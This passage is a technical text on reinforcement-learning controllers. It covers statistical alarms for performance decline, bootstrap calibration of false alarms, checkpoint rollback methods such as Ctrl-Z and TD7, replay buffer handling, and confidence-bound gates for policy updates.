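Many faults affect only part of an episode. A weak motor, for instance, may matter most while the robot accelerates. Greenberg and Mannor designed a partial-degradation test for such cases. It assumes that a fraction $p$ of the steps lose reward, but not which ones. The test scores every step by computing $\Sigma^{-1}(X - \mu)$, where $\mu$ lists the healthy mean for each reward in $X$. It adds up the scores for the same step across recent episodes, then sums only the lowest $pT$ of these totals. The test is close to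 optimal when rewards are normally distributed and the declines are small.

Both tests can also run in the middle of an episode, using the part of the covariance matrix that covers the steps so far.

### Setting the false alarm rate by resampling

The more often an alarm tests for a decline, the more likely it is to go off by accident. With $n$ independent tests that each have a false alarm probability $\alpha$, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - (1-\alpha)^n$. Greenberg and Mannor tested HalfCheetah 40 times per episode for 50 episodes, each time over both a short and a long stretch of past data, for a total of 4,000 tests. If these tests were independent and each had a 5% false alarm probability, at least one false alarm would be practically certain. The textbook correction of dividing the 5% by 4,000 is far too strict, because neighbouring tests use almost the same data.

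They set the threshold with a *bootstrap*, a method that creates artificial data by resampling real recordings:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the healthy recordings, allowing repeats, and join them into one long simulated run.
2. Carry out all the scheduled tests on this run. For each test, compute a p-value, the probability that a healthy policy would produce a result at least as low, and keep the smallest.
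3. Repeat this many times, and choose the threshold so that 5% of the smallest p-values are below it.

About 5% of healthy test periods will then set off the alarm. The CUSUM example has nearly the same rate, since one false alarm in 931 episodes is about a 5% chance per 50 episodes. Drawing whole episodes preserves the dependence between steps within each episode. The calculation took about 30 minutes per task and test on one processor core, and it only has to run once, before the controller goes into use.

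The same procedure can set $h$ for a CUSUM on returns that include occasional falls. But it can only reproduce what is in the recordings, so if they were all made on a dry laboratory floor, the 5% applies only to those conditions.

### What the tests detected and missed

Greenberg and Mannor tried their tests on three simulated tasks, including Pendulum, where the controller has to keep a pole upright, and Humanoid, where a simulated person has to walk without falling. After training, they froze each policy, recorded healthy episodes and then changed the simulation. They ran 100 trials for each change.

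| Task | Steps per episode | Healthy episodes recorded | Length of test period | Tests per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | 3,000 | 30 episodes | 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 episodes | 40 |
| Humanoid | 200 | 5,000 | 30 episodes | 10 |

False alarm rates were close to the intended 5% for every test. The tests differed most when the experimenters raised the control cost, the part of the reward that penalises strong motor commands. The weighted tests detected the rise in 100% of trials on all three tasks, usually within a few episodes. The plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test, a standard test for a change in a multi-component mean, had very poor detection rates. On Pendulum, the plain mean missed the rise even when the control cost tripled.

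The variance of the reward differs by up to five orders of magnitude between the steps of a Pendulum episode, so noise from the most variable steps hides a small, steady drop in a plain mean. On HalfCheetah, where the late steps are the noisiest, the standard tests sometimes detected a drop better from the first 100 steps of an episode than from ten complete episodes.

The setup of these experiments favours the weighted tests in some ways. A higher control cost does not change a frozen policy's movements and lowers the reward fairly evenly, close to the uniform decline the theory assumes. The CUSUM in the comparison ran on correlated rewards from within episodes, so its poor results are weak evidence of how a CUSUM on whole returns would perform.

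When the experimenters lengthened the pendulum's pole, the weighted tests missed the decline because some rewards dropped but the steps with the largest weights improved slightly. The partial-degradation test, with $p$ set to 0.9, also missed it because the weights were so extreme. With a shorter pole, the weighted tests detected a decline in the heavily weighted steps even when the overall mean had gone up. Greenberg and Mannor see this as an advantage, because it can reveal a small change before it does damage. But such an alarm should not trigger a rollback, since the return has improved. Their most reliable option was to run the plain mean, Hotelling's test and the partial test side by side, using the bootstrap to set one threshold for all three. This mixed test performed close to the best of its components on every change.

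### Monitoring more than the reward

More recent monitors also look at how the controller interacts with its surroundings. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) measured how well a robot's situation and action predict its next sensor readings, relative to the total uncertainty in all three. They disturbed 21 frozen HalfCheetah policies in eight ways each. Their monitor detected 89.3% of the disturbances with a median delay of 42 measurement windows, compared with 44.0% and 184 windows for an alarm on the reward.

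But the reward alarm in this comparison was a fixed threshold at three standard deviations, which is slow to detect small falls, as the CUSUM example showed. The new monitor also tracked four quantities and went off if any crossed its limit, so it had more chances to raise both true and false alarms.

A monitor that detects more changes may also detect more harmless ones. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) compared two kinds of signal on programs that play the video game Seaquest after the game was changed.

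| Alarm based on | Program now failing | Changed, but program still works | Nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How objects move, appear and disappear | 94% | 71% | 2.6% |
| Count of successes | 65% | 10% | 0.9% |

In 705 of the 1,000 changed cases, the program kept at least half its performance. Almost two thirds of the movement-based alarms after a change were therefore for programs that still worked, compared with about a quarter of the success-based alarms. As with alarms on a network's internal signals, test episodes should come before any rollback.

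### When the policy keeps learning

All these tests compare a controller with a fixed description of its healthy behaviour. Greenberg and Mannor's controllers did not learn while being tested, and their method does not directly apply to controllers that keep learning. Greenberg and Mannor needed about 300 healthy episodes on HalfCheetah to set the false alarm rate reliably. The walking robot would need an hour to record that many, but its policy changes every six minutes.

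Learning also moves the baseline. Suppose training raises the mean return from 100 to 130, and a bad update then drops it back to 100. A CUSUM with $m$ still at 100 would not raise an alarm, even though the update erased the entire gain from training.

Recomputing $m$ from the last 30 episodes fixes this case but makes a slow decline hard to detect. If the return declines by 0.05 points per episode, a new episode is on average only 0.8 points below the mean of the previous 30, and the alarm would go off only about twice as often as for a healthy policy. After 1,000 episodes, the policy would have lost half its return.

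The standard deviation of rewards can also fall, sometimes before the mean does. *RAGEN* (2025), a study of language models that learn multi-step tasks, reports a run in which the standard deviation dropped sharply at training step 40, while performance was near its best, and the mean collapsed at step 90. In another run, both collapsed near step 10. A drop in the standard deviation might therefore give early warning in some runs, but it also occurs when a policy becomes reliable.

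In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) tested alarms on returns while learning continued. In their simulation, one learner sees the colour of a goal and sends a message, and another must move to the correct landmark. Halfway through 40,000 episodes, they changed either the reward or the landmarks' colours. Their alarm measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the latest ten values and earlier ones in a window of 25. They tested it on three versions of the returns, with three training runs for each kind of change. The table gives the results when the reward changed.

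| Input to the alarm | Alarms before the change | Delay after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Raw returns | 0 | 18,424 episodes, and no alarm in two of three runs |
| Average of the last eight returns | 298 | 104 episodes |
| Recent variability of that average | 11 | 251 episodes |

The delay of 104 episodes with averaged returns, though the shortest, is no evidence that the change was detected. There were 298 alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67, so an alarm would usually follow soon after any given moment. Averaging probably causes these alarms because neighbouring averages share seven of their eight episodes, which again breaks the independence assumption. With raw returns, the threshold was so strict that an alarm required the latest ten returns to hardly overlap in value with the earlier ones.

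The version based on variability is the only usable one of the three, but a delay of 251 episodes would be 50 minutes for the walking robot, and the delays varied widely between runs. Some of its 11 early alarms may have been reactions to real progress in learning. The method squares the changes in the average, so it cannot distinguish a sudden improvement from a sudden decline. A rollback system would have to check the direction of the change separately.

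### Pausing learning to measure

The most direct way to keep the baseline fixed is to pause learning and run the current policy unchanged. These evaluation periods also remove the random actions that many algorithms add while learning, which lower the return by an amount that can change during training. In *Ctrl-Z*, each round includes 20 evaluation episodes, which make up 40% of the robot's episodes. Dasagi and colleagues compared the returns with a Mann–Whitney test, which uses only their ranking.

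Whether 20 episodes are enough depends on how much the return varies between episodes. If two policies each run for $n$ episodes, the difference between their mean returns has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of a single episode's return. For the walking robot, with $s = 10$ and $n = 20$, this is 3.2 points, so a 10-point fall is clear. The spacecraft landings in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* are much noisier, with $s$ around 100. Detecting a fall of 15 points, about a tenth of the best return, at three standard errors would take 800 landings per policy. That study started every checkpoint from the same 20 situations, which removes some of the luck from comparisons. Repeating the same starting situations is easy in a simulator but much harder with a real robot.

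*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) separates detection from learning in a different way. The algorithm regularly inserts a *probing episode* with random actions and uses the data only to look for changes. The learned policy does not affect the actions in these episodes, so a lasting change in the results must come from the environment. When it detects a change, the algorithm restarts learning and clears the detection records so that it never compares new data with an outdated baseline.

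Random actions would make the walking robot fall at once, so an engineer could use a known-good checkpoint for the probing episodes instead. If the checkpoint's return has also dropped, the floor or the robot has probably changed. If only the newest policy does badly, the latest updates are the more likely cause. The guarantees in *DARLING* would not apply to this version, because they cover much simpler problems and rely on random actions to try every option.

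Performance guarantees can also be useless in practice. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculated that the alarm in MASTER, an earlier method with a published guarantee, could not go off for at least $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ episodes, which is more than five trillion years at 12 seconds per episode. They also found an error in MASTER's proof.

### Updating the reference

A learning controller's reference return has to rise as the policy improves. If it also falls whenever recent returns fall, slow declines will go unnoticed. A sensible rule is to raise the reference only after an evaluation period confirms an improvement, and to lower it only when someone establishes that the task has become harder.

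The best average return so far is biased upward as a reference. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true mean of 100 and are evaluated for 20 episodes. The best of the ten averages will typically be about 103.4 by luck. A CUSUM with $m$ set to that value would give a false alarm about every 80 episodes instead of every 931. Evaluating the winning checkpoint again and using only the new episodes to set $m$ removes this bias.

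Other training runs can also serve as a reference, but a poor return early in a run may only mean slow learning. In the experiments on exploding critics, Bu and colleagues also tried a rule that stops a run if its return is below the median of other runs. Applied at step 15,000 of 80,000 on the two-legged walker, this rule wasted 588,000 more steps than it saved, with each wrong stop counted as the loss of a full run. The alarm on growing value estimates saved 444,000 steps.

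The monitor can also keep learning. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested monitors that predict whether a robot's current attempt at a task will fail. In the first 20 episodes after conditions changed, monitors that kept learning raised the alarm in 79% to 95% of failing attempts, depending on the set of tasks, compared with 44% to 92% for frozen monitors. Both kinds kept false alarms on successful attempts near the 10% target. A third kind reset itself only after a statistical test detected a change. With three of the robot policies, the test never detected one, so this monitor did no better than a frozen one.

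### How much decline to tolerate

With enough episodes, even a half-point fall in return becomes statistically significant, but rolling back for it would make little sense. Ordinary updates move a learning policy's return up and down a little, and some temporary losses lead to later gains. The engineer must therefore decide how large a fall justifies a rollback.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes an alarm for classifiers that keep adapting after deployment. The user chooses how much of an increase in error to tolerate, and the method limits the probability that the alarm goes off while the increase is within that tolerance. This guarantee does not cover reinforcement learning, where the policy affects which situations come next.

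In CUSUM, an engineer can get a similar effect by subtracting the tolerated decline from $m$. If the walking robot may lose 5 points, $m$ becomes 95. A fall to 85 then takes 10.4 episodes to detect, and a fall to 90 takes 38 instead of 10.4. If the policy's mean return stays at 100, false alarms drop to roughly one in 100,000 episodes, or two weeks of continuous walking.

*What Broke & Why* recommends setting all alarm limits before a training run begins. After a collapse, it is nearly always possible to find a limit that would have caught it, but that is no evidence that the same limit will work on the next run.

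## Reverting to an earlier checkpoint

Once an engineer has confirmed in test episodes that a policy has got worse, they can load an older one. They still have to choose a checkpoint, decide how much of the learner's state to restore with it, and change something so that training does not fail the same way again.

### How Ctrl-Z decides

Ctrl-Z, the 2019 method of Dasagi and colleagues, automates the decision to revert. It repeats this cycle:

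1. Train for 30 episodes.
2. Freeze the networks, run 20 evaluation episodes, and save the weights together with the 20 returns.
3. Compare these returns with the saved returns of every earlier checkpoint.
4. If the current policy does badly enough against any of them, restore the checkpoint that beats it by the widest margin.

A cycle would take the walking robot ten minutes. The evaluation episodes also go into the replay buffer, so the learner can still train on them.

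For the comparison, Ctrl-Z pairs every current return with every earlier one and computes the share of pairs that the current policy wins:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\!\left(R^{\text{current}}_i > R^{\text{earlier}}_j\right).$$

Here $M$ is the number of evaluation episodes, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The share is about 0.5 when the two policies are equally good. Ctrl-Z reverts when the share drops below 0.1.

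Suppose each policy has run only five episodes. The earlier checkpoint earned 250, 290, 310, 330 and 350.

| Current return | Earlier returns it beats | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | None | 0 |
| 240 | None | 0 |
| 255 | 250 | 1 |
| 260 | 250 | 1 |
| 300 | 250, 290 | 2 |

The current policy wins 4 of 25 pairs, so $\rho$ is 0.16 and Ctrl-Z keeps it, even though the mean return has fallen from 306 to 253. The Mann–Whitney test counts wins in the same way, then calculates how likely so few would be if the two policies were equally good. There are 4 or fewer wins in 12 of the 252 possible orderings, or 4.8%, so the decline is significant at the usual 5% level.

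Dasagi and colleagues call 0.1 a significance threshold, but it actually sets how large a fall has to be. To see how large, suppose both sets of returns follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $s$, and the mean has dropped by $d$ standard deviations. The difference between a current and an earlier return then has a mean of $-ds$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so

$$\rho = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

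where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting $\rho$ to 0.1 gives $d = 1.28 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.8$. The walking robot's returns have a standard deviation of 10, so its mean would have to fall by about 18 points.

| Fall in mean return | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| 5 points | 0.36 |
| 10 points | 0.24 |
| 18 points | 0.10 |
| 25 points | 0.04 |

With 20 episodes per policy, two equally good policies would produce a share below 0.1 less than once in 100,000 comparisons, so Ctrl-Z almost never reverts by accident. But it would detect a 10-point fall in only 1% to 2% of comparisons. Running more evaluation episodes would lower that rate further, because the measured share would settle closer to 0.24. A threshold of 0.35 would detect the same fall in about 90% of comparisons. But equally good policies would produce a share below 0.35 in about 5% of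 comparisons, and the chance of an accidental revert would be higher still because Ctrl-Z compares each policy with every stored checkpoint.

Those many comparisons do help against slow declines. A policy that loses a little in each cycle is still compared with its best ancestor, so Ctrl-Z can react once the losses add up to about 18 points.

Counting wins also ignores how badly an episode went. Dasagi and colleagues chose this measure partly because outliers and the scale of the reward don't affect it, but this is a weakness for a robot that can fall. Suppose the walking robot used to finish every episode and now falls in three quarters of them, but walks as well as before in the rest. It wins half the pairs from its good episodes and none from the others, so $\rho = 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$ and Ctrl-Z keeps the policy. The robot would have to fall in more than 80% of episodes to trigger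 a reversion. An engineer who cares about falls should count them separately.

### What Ctrl-Z achieved in simulation

Dasagi and colleagues added Ctrl-Z to two algorithms, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and its more stable successor, TD3. DDPG trains a policy and a critic from a replay buffer. TD3 adds a second critic and uses the lower of the two estimates. Both algorithms trained for a million steps to control six simulated robots.

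They chose the threshold on a separate task, balancing a pole on a cart, using a simple learning algorithm known for its noisy updates. Thresholds between 0.05 and 0.2 worked best across 50 runs per setting.

One experiment doubled DDPG's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.002. Plain DDPG took a long time to recover from its drops in performance, while Ctrl-Z restored the return quickly. Another experiment set every hyperparameter (a setting of the learning algorithm, such as the learning rate) at random between 50% and 150% of its recommended value. It compared average returns over the whole training run, which is a sensible measure for a robot that works while it learns. Ctrl-Z improved DDPG on five of the six robots and made no significant difference to TD3.

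The count of five seems to include any robot on which at least one version of the method beat plain DDPG. Some versions compared means instead of counting wins, so the method had several chances to do better. The pattern still makes sense, because rollback can help most when a learner often collapses. All of these results come from simulation, where evaluating a broken policy for 20 episodes does no damage.

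### Using the best policy while learning continues

A rollback discards everything the learner has done since the checkpoint, including anything useful. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) presents TD7, a version of TD3 with several improvements, which avoids this loss. TD7 saves the best policy found so far and uses it for the task, while learning continues from the current weights, even when they perform poorly.

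This separation is useful even for algorithms considered stable. Fujimoto and colleagues trained TD3 for 5 million steps and tested it every 5,000. During the last million steps, there was about a 30% chance that at least one of the next ten tests would be 50% worse than the current one.

TD7 holds the policy fixed for up to 20 assessment episodes and scores it by the lowest return among them. If an episode scores below the saved policy's minimum, the assessment ends and training resumes, so bad policies use up few episodes. If none of the 20 does, the policy replaces the saved one. This rule can detect occasional falls that Ctrl-Z misses, but a policy that falls in 5% of episodes still has a 36% chance of completing all 20 without a fall.

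Long assessments slow down early learning because the robot keeps collecting data with an outdated policy. With up to 50 assessment episodes from the start, the simulated humanoid's return after 300,000 steps was 2,060, compared with 5,332 for standard TD7. Standard TD7 therefore uses a single assessment episode until step 750,000, then allows 20. At that point, it multiplies the saved policy's score by 0.9, because a score from one episode may have been lucky. This correction works only for positive returns, since multiplying −100 by 0.9 gives −90, which makes the saved policy harder to beat.

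The table compares TD7 with and without checkpoints after 5 million steps, with averages over ten runs and 95% confidence intervals.

| Simulated robot | With checkpoints | Without checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 18,165 ± 255 | 18,328 ± 331 |
| Hopper | 4,075 ± 225 | 3,851 ± 372 |
| Walker2d | 7,397 ± 454 | 6,519 ± 209 |
| Ant | 10,133 ± 966 | 10,388 ± 1,024 |
| Humanoid | 10,281 ± 588 | 9,521 ± 820 |

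Only Walker2d shows a clear difference. But dips come at different times in separate runs, so averaging over ten runs smooths them out. Someone with one robot would still experience every dip. Scoring policies by their mean instead of their minimum gave similar results.

TD7's design fits best when training and work happen on separate machines, such as a test robot and a delivery robot. If the same robot does both, it still runs the current policy during training and falls when that policy is bad. TD7 also doesn't repair the learner, so if the current network has permanently lost its ability to learn, the saved policy remains usable but will never improve.

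### Copying from a better learner

When many learners train in parallel, a failing one can copy a successful one instead of reverting to its own earlier checkpoint. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, trained between 10 and 80 game-playing programs at once, each with its own hyperparameters. Every 1 to 10 million steps, each program compared its last ten returns with those of the others. Under one rule, a program in the bottom 20% copied the weights and hyperparameters of a random program in the top 20%. Under another, it picked another program at random and copied it only if that program's mean return was significantly higher in a t-test.

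The copying program then multiplied each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and continued learning from the good weights. Ctrl-Z instead resumes with the same hyperparameters it had before the collapse.

The population averaged 106% of human performance on a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks and 181% on four Atari games. The same number of programs searching for hyperparameters at random averaged 93% and 147%. Copying only the weights helped less than copying both the weights and the hyperparameters.

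The method favours whatever scores well now. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that this can hurt performance later in training, because good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for a long time before lowering it. Small populations also lose variety. Jaderberg and colleagues found that results became more variable with ten or fewer programs and were consistently good with 20 to 40. Populations of that size are easy to run in simulation, but needing one rules out the method for a single robot.

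### What a checkpoint has to contain

Running an old policy requires only the parts that turn sensor readings into actions, but resuming learning requires everything in the table.

| Part | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Policy, with any network that processes its inputs | The robot does not behave as it did before |
| Critics | Inflated estimates push the restored policy back towards bad actions |
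| Target networks, the slowly updated copies that compute the critics' training targets | The restored critics train towards inflated values |
| Optimiser state | The first updates continue in the direction of the collapse |
| Input normalisation | The policy receives rescaled sensor readings |
| Learning settings | A schedule resumes at the wrong learning rate |

Restoring only the policy network may not bring back a controller's earlier behaviour. In TD7, the policy reads the output of an encoder, a second network that summarises the sensor readings and also keeps learning. A later encoder would describe the same situation with different numbers, so TD7 saves the matching encoder with each policy.

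Input normalisation is easy to overlook when restoring a checkpoint because it is not a network. Many controllers subtract a running mean from each sensor reading and divide the result by a running standard deviation. Suppose a knee turns at 2 radians per second. While the robot walks well, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the policy receives 2. If a long period of stumbling raises the standard deviation to 4 and leaves the mean at 0, the policy receives 0.5 for the same speed. An engineer who restores the old weights but keeps the new statistics will have a policy that responds as if the knee were turning at 0.5 radians per second.

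Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, saves some of these parts. According to its *On saving and loading*, it stores the policy, optimisers, settings and additional variables in one archive, along with the library's version number. The archive has no separate file for the replay buffer, so an engineer should check whether restoring the learner also restores its past experience.

**The optimiser state** can be restored or cleared. Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, studied what happens to Adam's running averages when the critic's training target changes. In a deep Q-learning program on 12 Atari games, the target changed every 8,000 updates. The cosine similarity between Adam's average gradient and the latest gradient was 0.39 just before a change and −0.002 just after, so the average no longer indicated a useful direction. Clearing the averages at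 every change often improved scores.

A rollback changes the weights, critic and targets all at once, so averages left over from the collapse are probably at least as misleading. Clearing them has a side effect, however. After the first gradient $g$, Adam's bias-corrected averages are $g$ and $g^2$, so the step is

$$\eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2}} = \pm\eta.$$

Every weight therefore moves by the full learning rate $\eta$, even when its gradient is tiny. A lower learning rate for the first few updates limits the harm. Ctrl-Z's experiments largely avoided this problem because Dasagi and colleagues deliberately used an optimiser without momentum.

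### What to do with the replay buffer

After a rollback, the buffer still contains experience from the collapsed policy. The engineer can keep it, remove the part collected since the checkpoint, or start with an empty buffer.

Starting with an empty replay buffer after a rollback is usually the worst choice. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes learners that periodically reset their networks to random weights. They recovered quickly, within a few thousand steps in one task, because they still had their old experience. When the buffer was also emptied at regular intervals, they performed much worse.

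Even a good policy and critic can fail if their old data are missing. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained robot controllers on recordings, deleted the recordings, and then continued training the controllers online. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of two algorithms dropped almost to zero and did not recover.

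Zhou and colleagues trace this to what they call a downward spiral. The algorithms had trained their critics to give low values to unfamiliar actions. Once online, the policy encountered slightly unfamiliar situations, and the critic's targets included these low values. Training spread the underestimates to the actions the policy was taking, which lowered the next targets too. By the time the critic recovered, the policy had lost its skill.

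The remedy was to run the frozen policy for 5,000 steps, which would be 100 seconds for the walking robot, and put the experience in the buffer before learning began. The method then learned faster than the alternatives, including ones that kept the recordings. A critic without this built-in pessimism may not spiral downwards in the same way, but a few warm-up episodes take little time and also confirm that the restored policy still works.

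Removing only the bad episodes seems like a safe compromise, and some software makes it easy. RLinf's *Replay Buffer Tutorial* describes a reinforcement-learning library that names each saved run with an identifier for the weights that produced it and the number of updates made by that point. An engineer could use these labels to find and delete every run the collapsed policy produced.

But the critic may need those failures in its training data. Experiments by Hussing and colleagues suggested that critics tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from their data. If the restored critic isn't trained on examples of the shuffling gait leading to a fall, it may lead the policy back to that gait. It therefore makes sense to delete data with faulty sensor readings or wrong rewards but keep accurate records of failures. If failures fill most of the buffer, the algorithm can sample them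 less often.

*Learning to Fold* (2026) is an account of a prizewinning entry in a robot-folding competition. Four times during training, its author rolled back to a checkpoint from a few days earlier and trained it on all the data collected since, including data from the newer policies. The author reports that this reliably freed the policy from habits it had become stuck in under continuous training, but ran no comparison without rollbacks, so this is one practitioner's experience.

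### When the collapse comes back

If a high learning rate caused the collapse, continuing at the same rate after restoring old weights may well cause another. The controller could then spend days repeatedly improving to the same level of performance, collapsing and reverting.

Ctrl-Z does not change the settings after a reversion. The second attempt can still go better, because the robot explores different actions, the algorithm draws different samples from the buffer, and the buffer contains more data. Random variation alone may be enough to avoid another collapse if one unlucky update caused the first. Dasagi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not use the evaluation results to find out why a policy failed.

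Language-model engineers more often combine a rollback with a change of settings. The guide *What Broke & Why* advises saving a checkpoint as soon as a warning sign appears and then lowering the learning rate, without waiting for the reward to fall. In the runs it describes, the model's behaviour changed about 15 training steps before the reward collapsed.

*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates such a response for a language model that answers questions by searching the web and inspecting images. The response is triggered only when the entropy of the model's choices drops sharply while its average score stays flat. A drop in entropy alone is not enough, because a model that has found a good strategy should become more predictable. Once triggered, the system restores the policy and optimiser from before the drop, cuts the learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.5 \times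 10^{-6}$, and strengthens a bonus for varied choices.

Both continuations started from the checkpoint at step 20. The one with new settings eventually regained its entropy, drifted more slowly from the original model and reached a higher validation score than the one with old settings. This is useful evidence that changing the settings after a rollback can break the loop. But it is a single comparison in which two settings changed together, and the published continuation covers only five training steps, although each step used a large batch of 512 attempts that took about 25 minutes to collect.

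A controller that runs unattended could follow a fixed plan, such as halving the learning rate after every rollback to the same checkpoint. If it still fails after three rollbacks, the checkpoint may already contain the cause, as when a network loses plasticity long before its return falls. An engineer should therefore keep some much older checkpoints as well as the recent best ones. The calibrated partial resets of McCutcheon and colleagues may reduce the need to roll back that far. If the controller collapses again even from an old checkpoint, it is safer to stop learning and run a fixed policy until someone finds the cause.

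### Why the best checkpoint is partly lucky

As the previous section showed, the best of several equally good checkpoints owes its lead to luck. Real checkpoints differ in quality, so part of a high score is usually deserved. Suppose the true means of the walking robot's checkpoints are normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of $\tau = 2$. An average over 20 episodes has a standard error of $e = 10/\sqrt{20} \approx 2.2$. For a checkpoint that scores $x$, the best estimate of its true mean is

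$$100 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + e^2}\,(x - 100).$$

The fraction is $4/9$, so a checkpoint that scores 106 probably has a true mean of about 102.7, with more than half of its apparent lead due to luck.

This luck can do lasting damage if the system never retests the checkpoint. In TD7, for example, a new policy replaces the saved one only if its worst episode is better than the saved policy's worst. If 20 policies are equally good and TD7 tests them in turn for 20 episodes each, the last has only a 5% chance of replacing the saved policy. Ctrl-Z likewise compares new policies with saved returns, so one lucky evaluation can make a checkpoint look like the best one to restore for the rest of the run.

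Evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a solution and keep the better version, have the same problem. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) explains that an overrated solution can block progress for a long time because every new solution seems worse. The algorithms it studies therefore score the current solution again in every round. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Lim and Flageat, 2023) describes a related problem in algorithms that collect many different good solutions. Noisy evaluations fill these collections with solutions that perform worse when tested again.

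Yet constant re-testing can cause a good solution to be replaced after one unlucky test. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) shows that a very simple evolutionary algorithm can tolerate more noise if it never re-scores the current solution. That result concerns strings of zeros and ones with occasional random errors, which are quite unlike a robot's returns, but it is a good reason not to discard a checkpoint after one poor re-test.

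A practical compromise is to run extra episodes only for the leading candidates, which the review *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) calls adaptive sampling. The walking robot could run its top five checkpoints for 20 more episodes each, which takes 20 minutes, and rank them by the average of old and new returns. That average still includes some of the original luck, so the winner's reference return should come from new episodes. Re-testing also shows whether the checkpoint still suits the robot after a repair or software update, which stored scores can't show.

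### Recovering without a rollback

Performance sometimes recovers from a drop without a rollback. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on four algorithms trained on one task after another. After at least one switch, performance on an earlier task dropped sharply and then recovered partly or completely as training continued. This happened even when the learner kept its optimiser state and replay buffer. An immediate rollback would have discarded what the learner had gained on the new task.

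Zhang and colleagues tested recovery without reversion more directly in their January 2026 experiment, which trained 23 PPO controllers on a corrupted signal. The corruption reversed the signal's sign with probability $p$, which multiplies the signal by $1 - 2p$ on average. At $p = 0.5$ the average signal is zero, and at $p = 0.7$ it is reversed and has 40% of its usual strength. When the corruption stopped, training continued from the damaged weights.

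One group of controllers ran plain PPO. In the other, the learning rate dropped by 15% whenever the return fell by more than a set percentage from one update to the next. The rule compares only consecutive updates, so a slow decline would not trigger it.

| Loss of return during corruption | Checkpoints | Adaptive rate had the better final return | Adaptive rate recovered more efficiently |
|---|---|---|---|
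| Under 30% | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| 30% to 50% | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 50% or more | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Both versions recovered quickly from mild losses. Zhang and colleagues see the main benefit of the adaptive rate in the middle group, where the adaptive version recovered more efficiently in six of eight cases. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about one time in seven. Across all 23 checkpoints, the adaptive version recovered more efficiently in 12 cases and the other version in 11.

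Zhang and colleagues give contradictory accounts of checkpoint 23, one of the worst collapses. In one place they report that it began to recover earlier with the adaptive rate, and in another that it did not recover at all.

The experiment did not include a rollback for comparison. Reloading the starting checkpoint would have restored most of the lost return at once, because the simulated world never changed. Waiting makes more sense when the task has changed, as in the stability-gap experiments, because the old policy may perform poorly on the new task.

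## Testing an update before it takes control

By the time a rollback happens, the robot has already spent several minutes walking badly. An update gate tests the new policy before it takes over. Write $J(\pi)$ for the mean return that a policy $\pi$ would earn over a very large number of episodes under stated conditions. The gate has to decide whether

$$\Delta = J(\text{candidate}) - J(\text{incumbent})$$

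is greater than zero, or greater than some chosen margin. Engineers can only estimate $\Delta$ from a limited number of episodes. A cautious gate therefore calculates a lower confidence bound, a figure that exceeds the true $\Delta$ in at most, say, 5% of tests. It accepts the candidate only if that bound is positive.

A gate can accept a worse policy or reject a better one. The second error is easier to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong. Suppose the walking robot runs the candidate and the incumbent for 20 episodes each. As before, the difference between their means has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the candidate must finish 5.2 points ahead to pass at the 5% level. A candidate that is truly 3 points better will pass only about a quarter of the time. To accept it 80% of the time, the gate needs 137 episodes per policy. That is 55 minutes of walking, and the learning algorithm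 produces a new candidate after every six minutes. As Luo and colleagues point out, each candidate also requires resets and supervision on a physical robot and adds wear, so a change has to show a benefit within a few trials.

### Judging a policy from old recordings

The cheapest test would need no new episodes at all. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh estimate a new policy's return from episodes that older policies recorded. Each episode gets an *importance weight*,

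$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

which measures how much more likely the new policy was to take the recorded actions. For example, suppose an episode has one step, and the old policy chose a long stride half the time. If the new policy would choose it 80% of the time, a recorded long stride counts 1.6 times and a short one 0.4 times. The average of $w$ times the return is then correct on average for the new policy, provided the old policy sometimes tried everything the new one does.

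To turn this average into a gate, Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and compute the lower bound

$$\bar X_c - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_c^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

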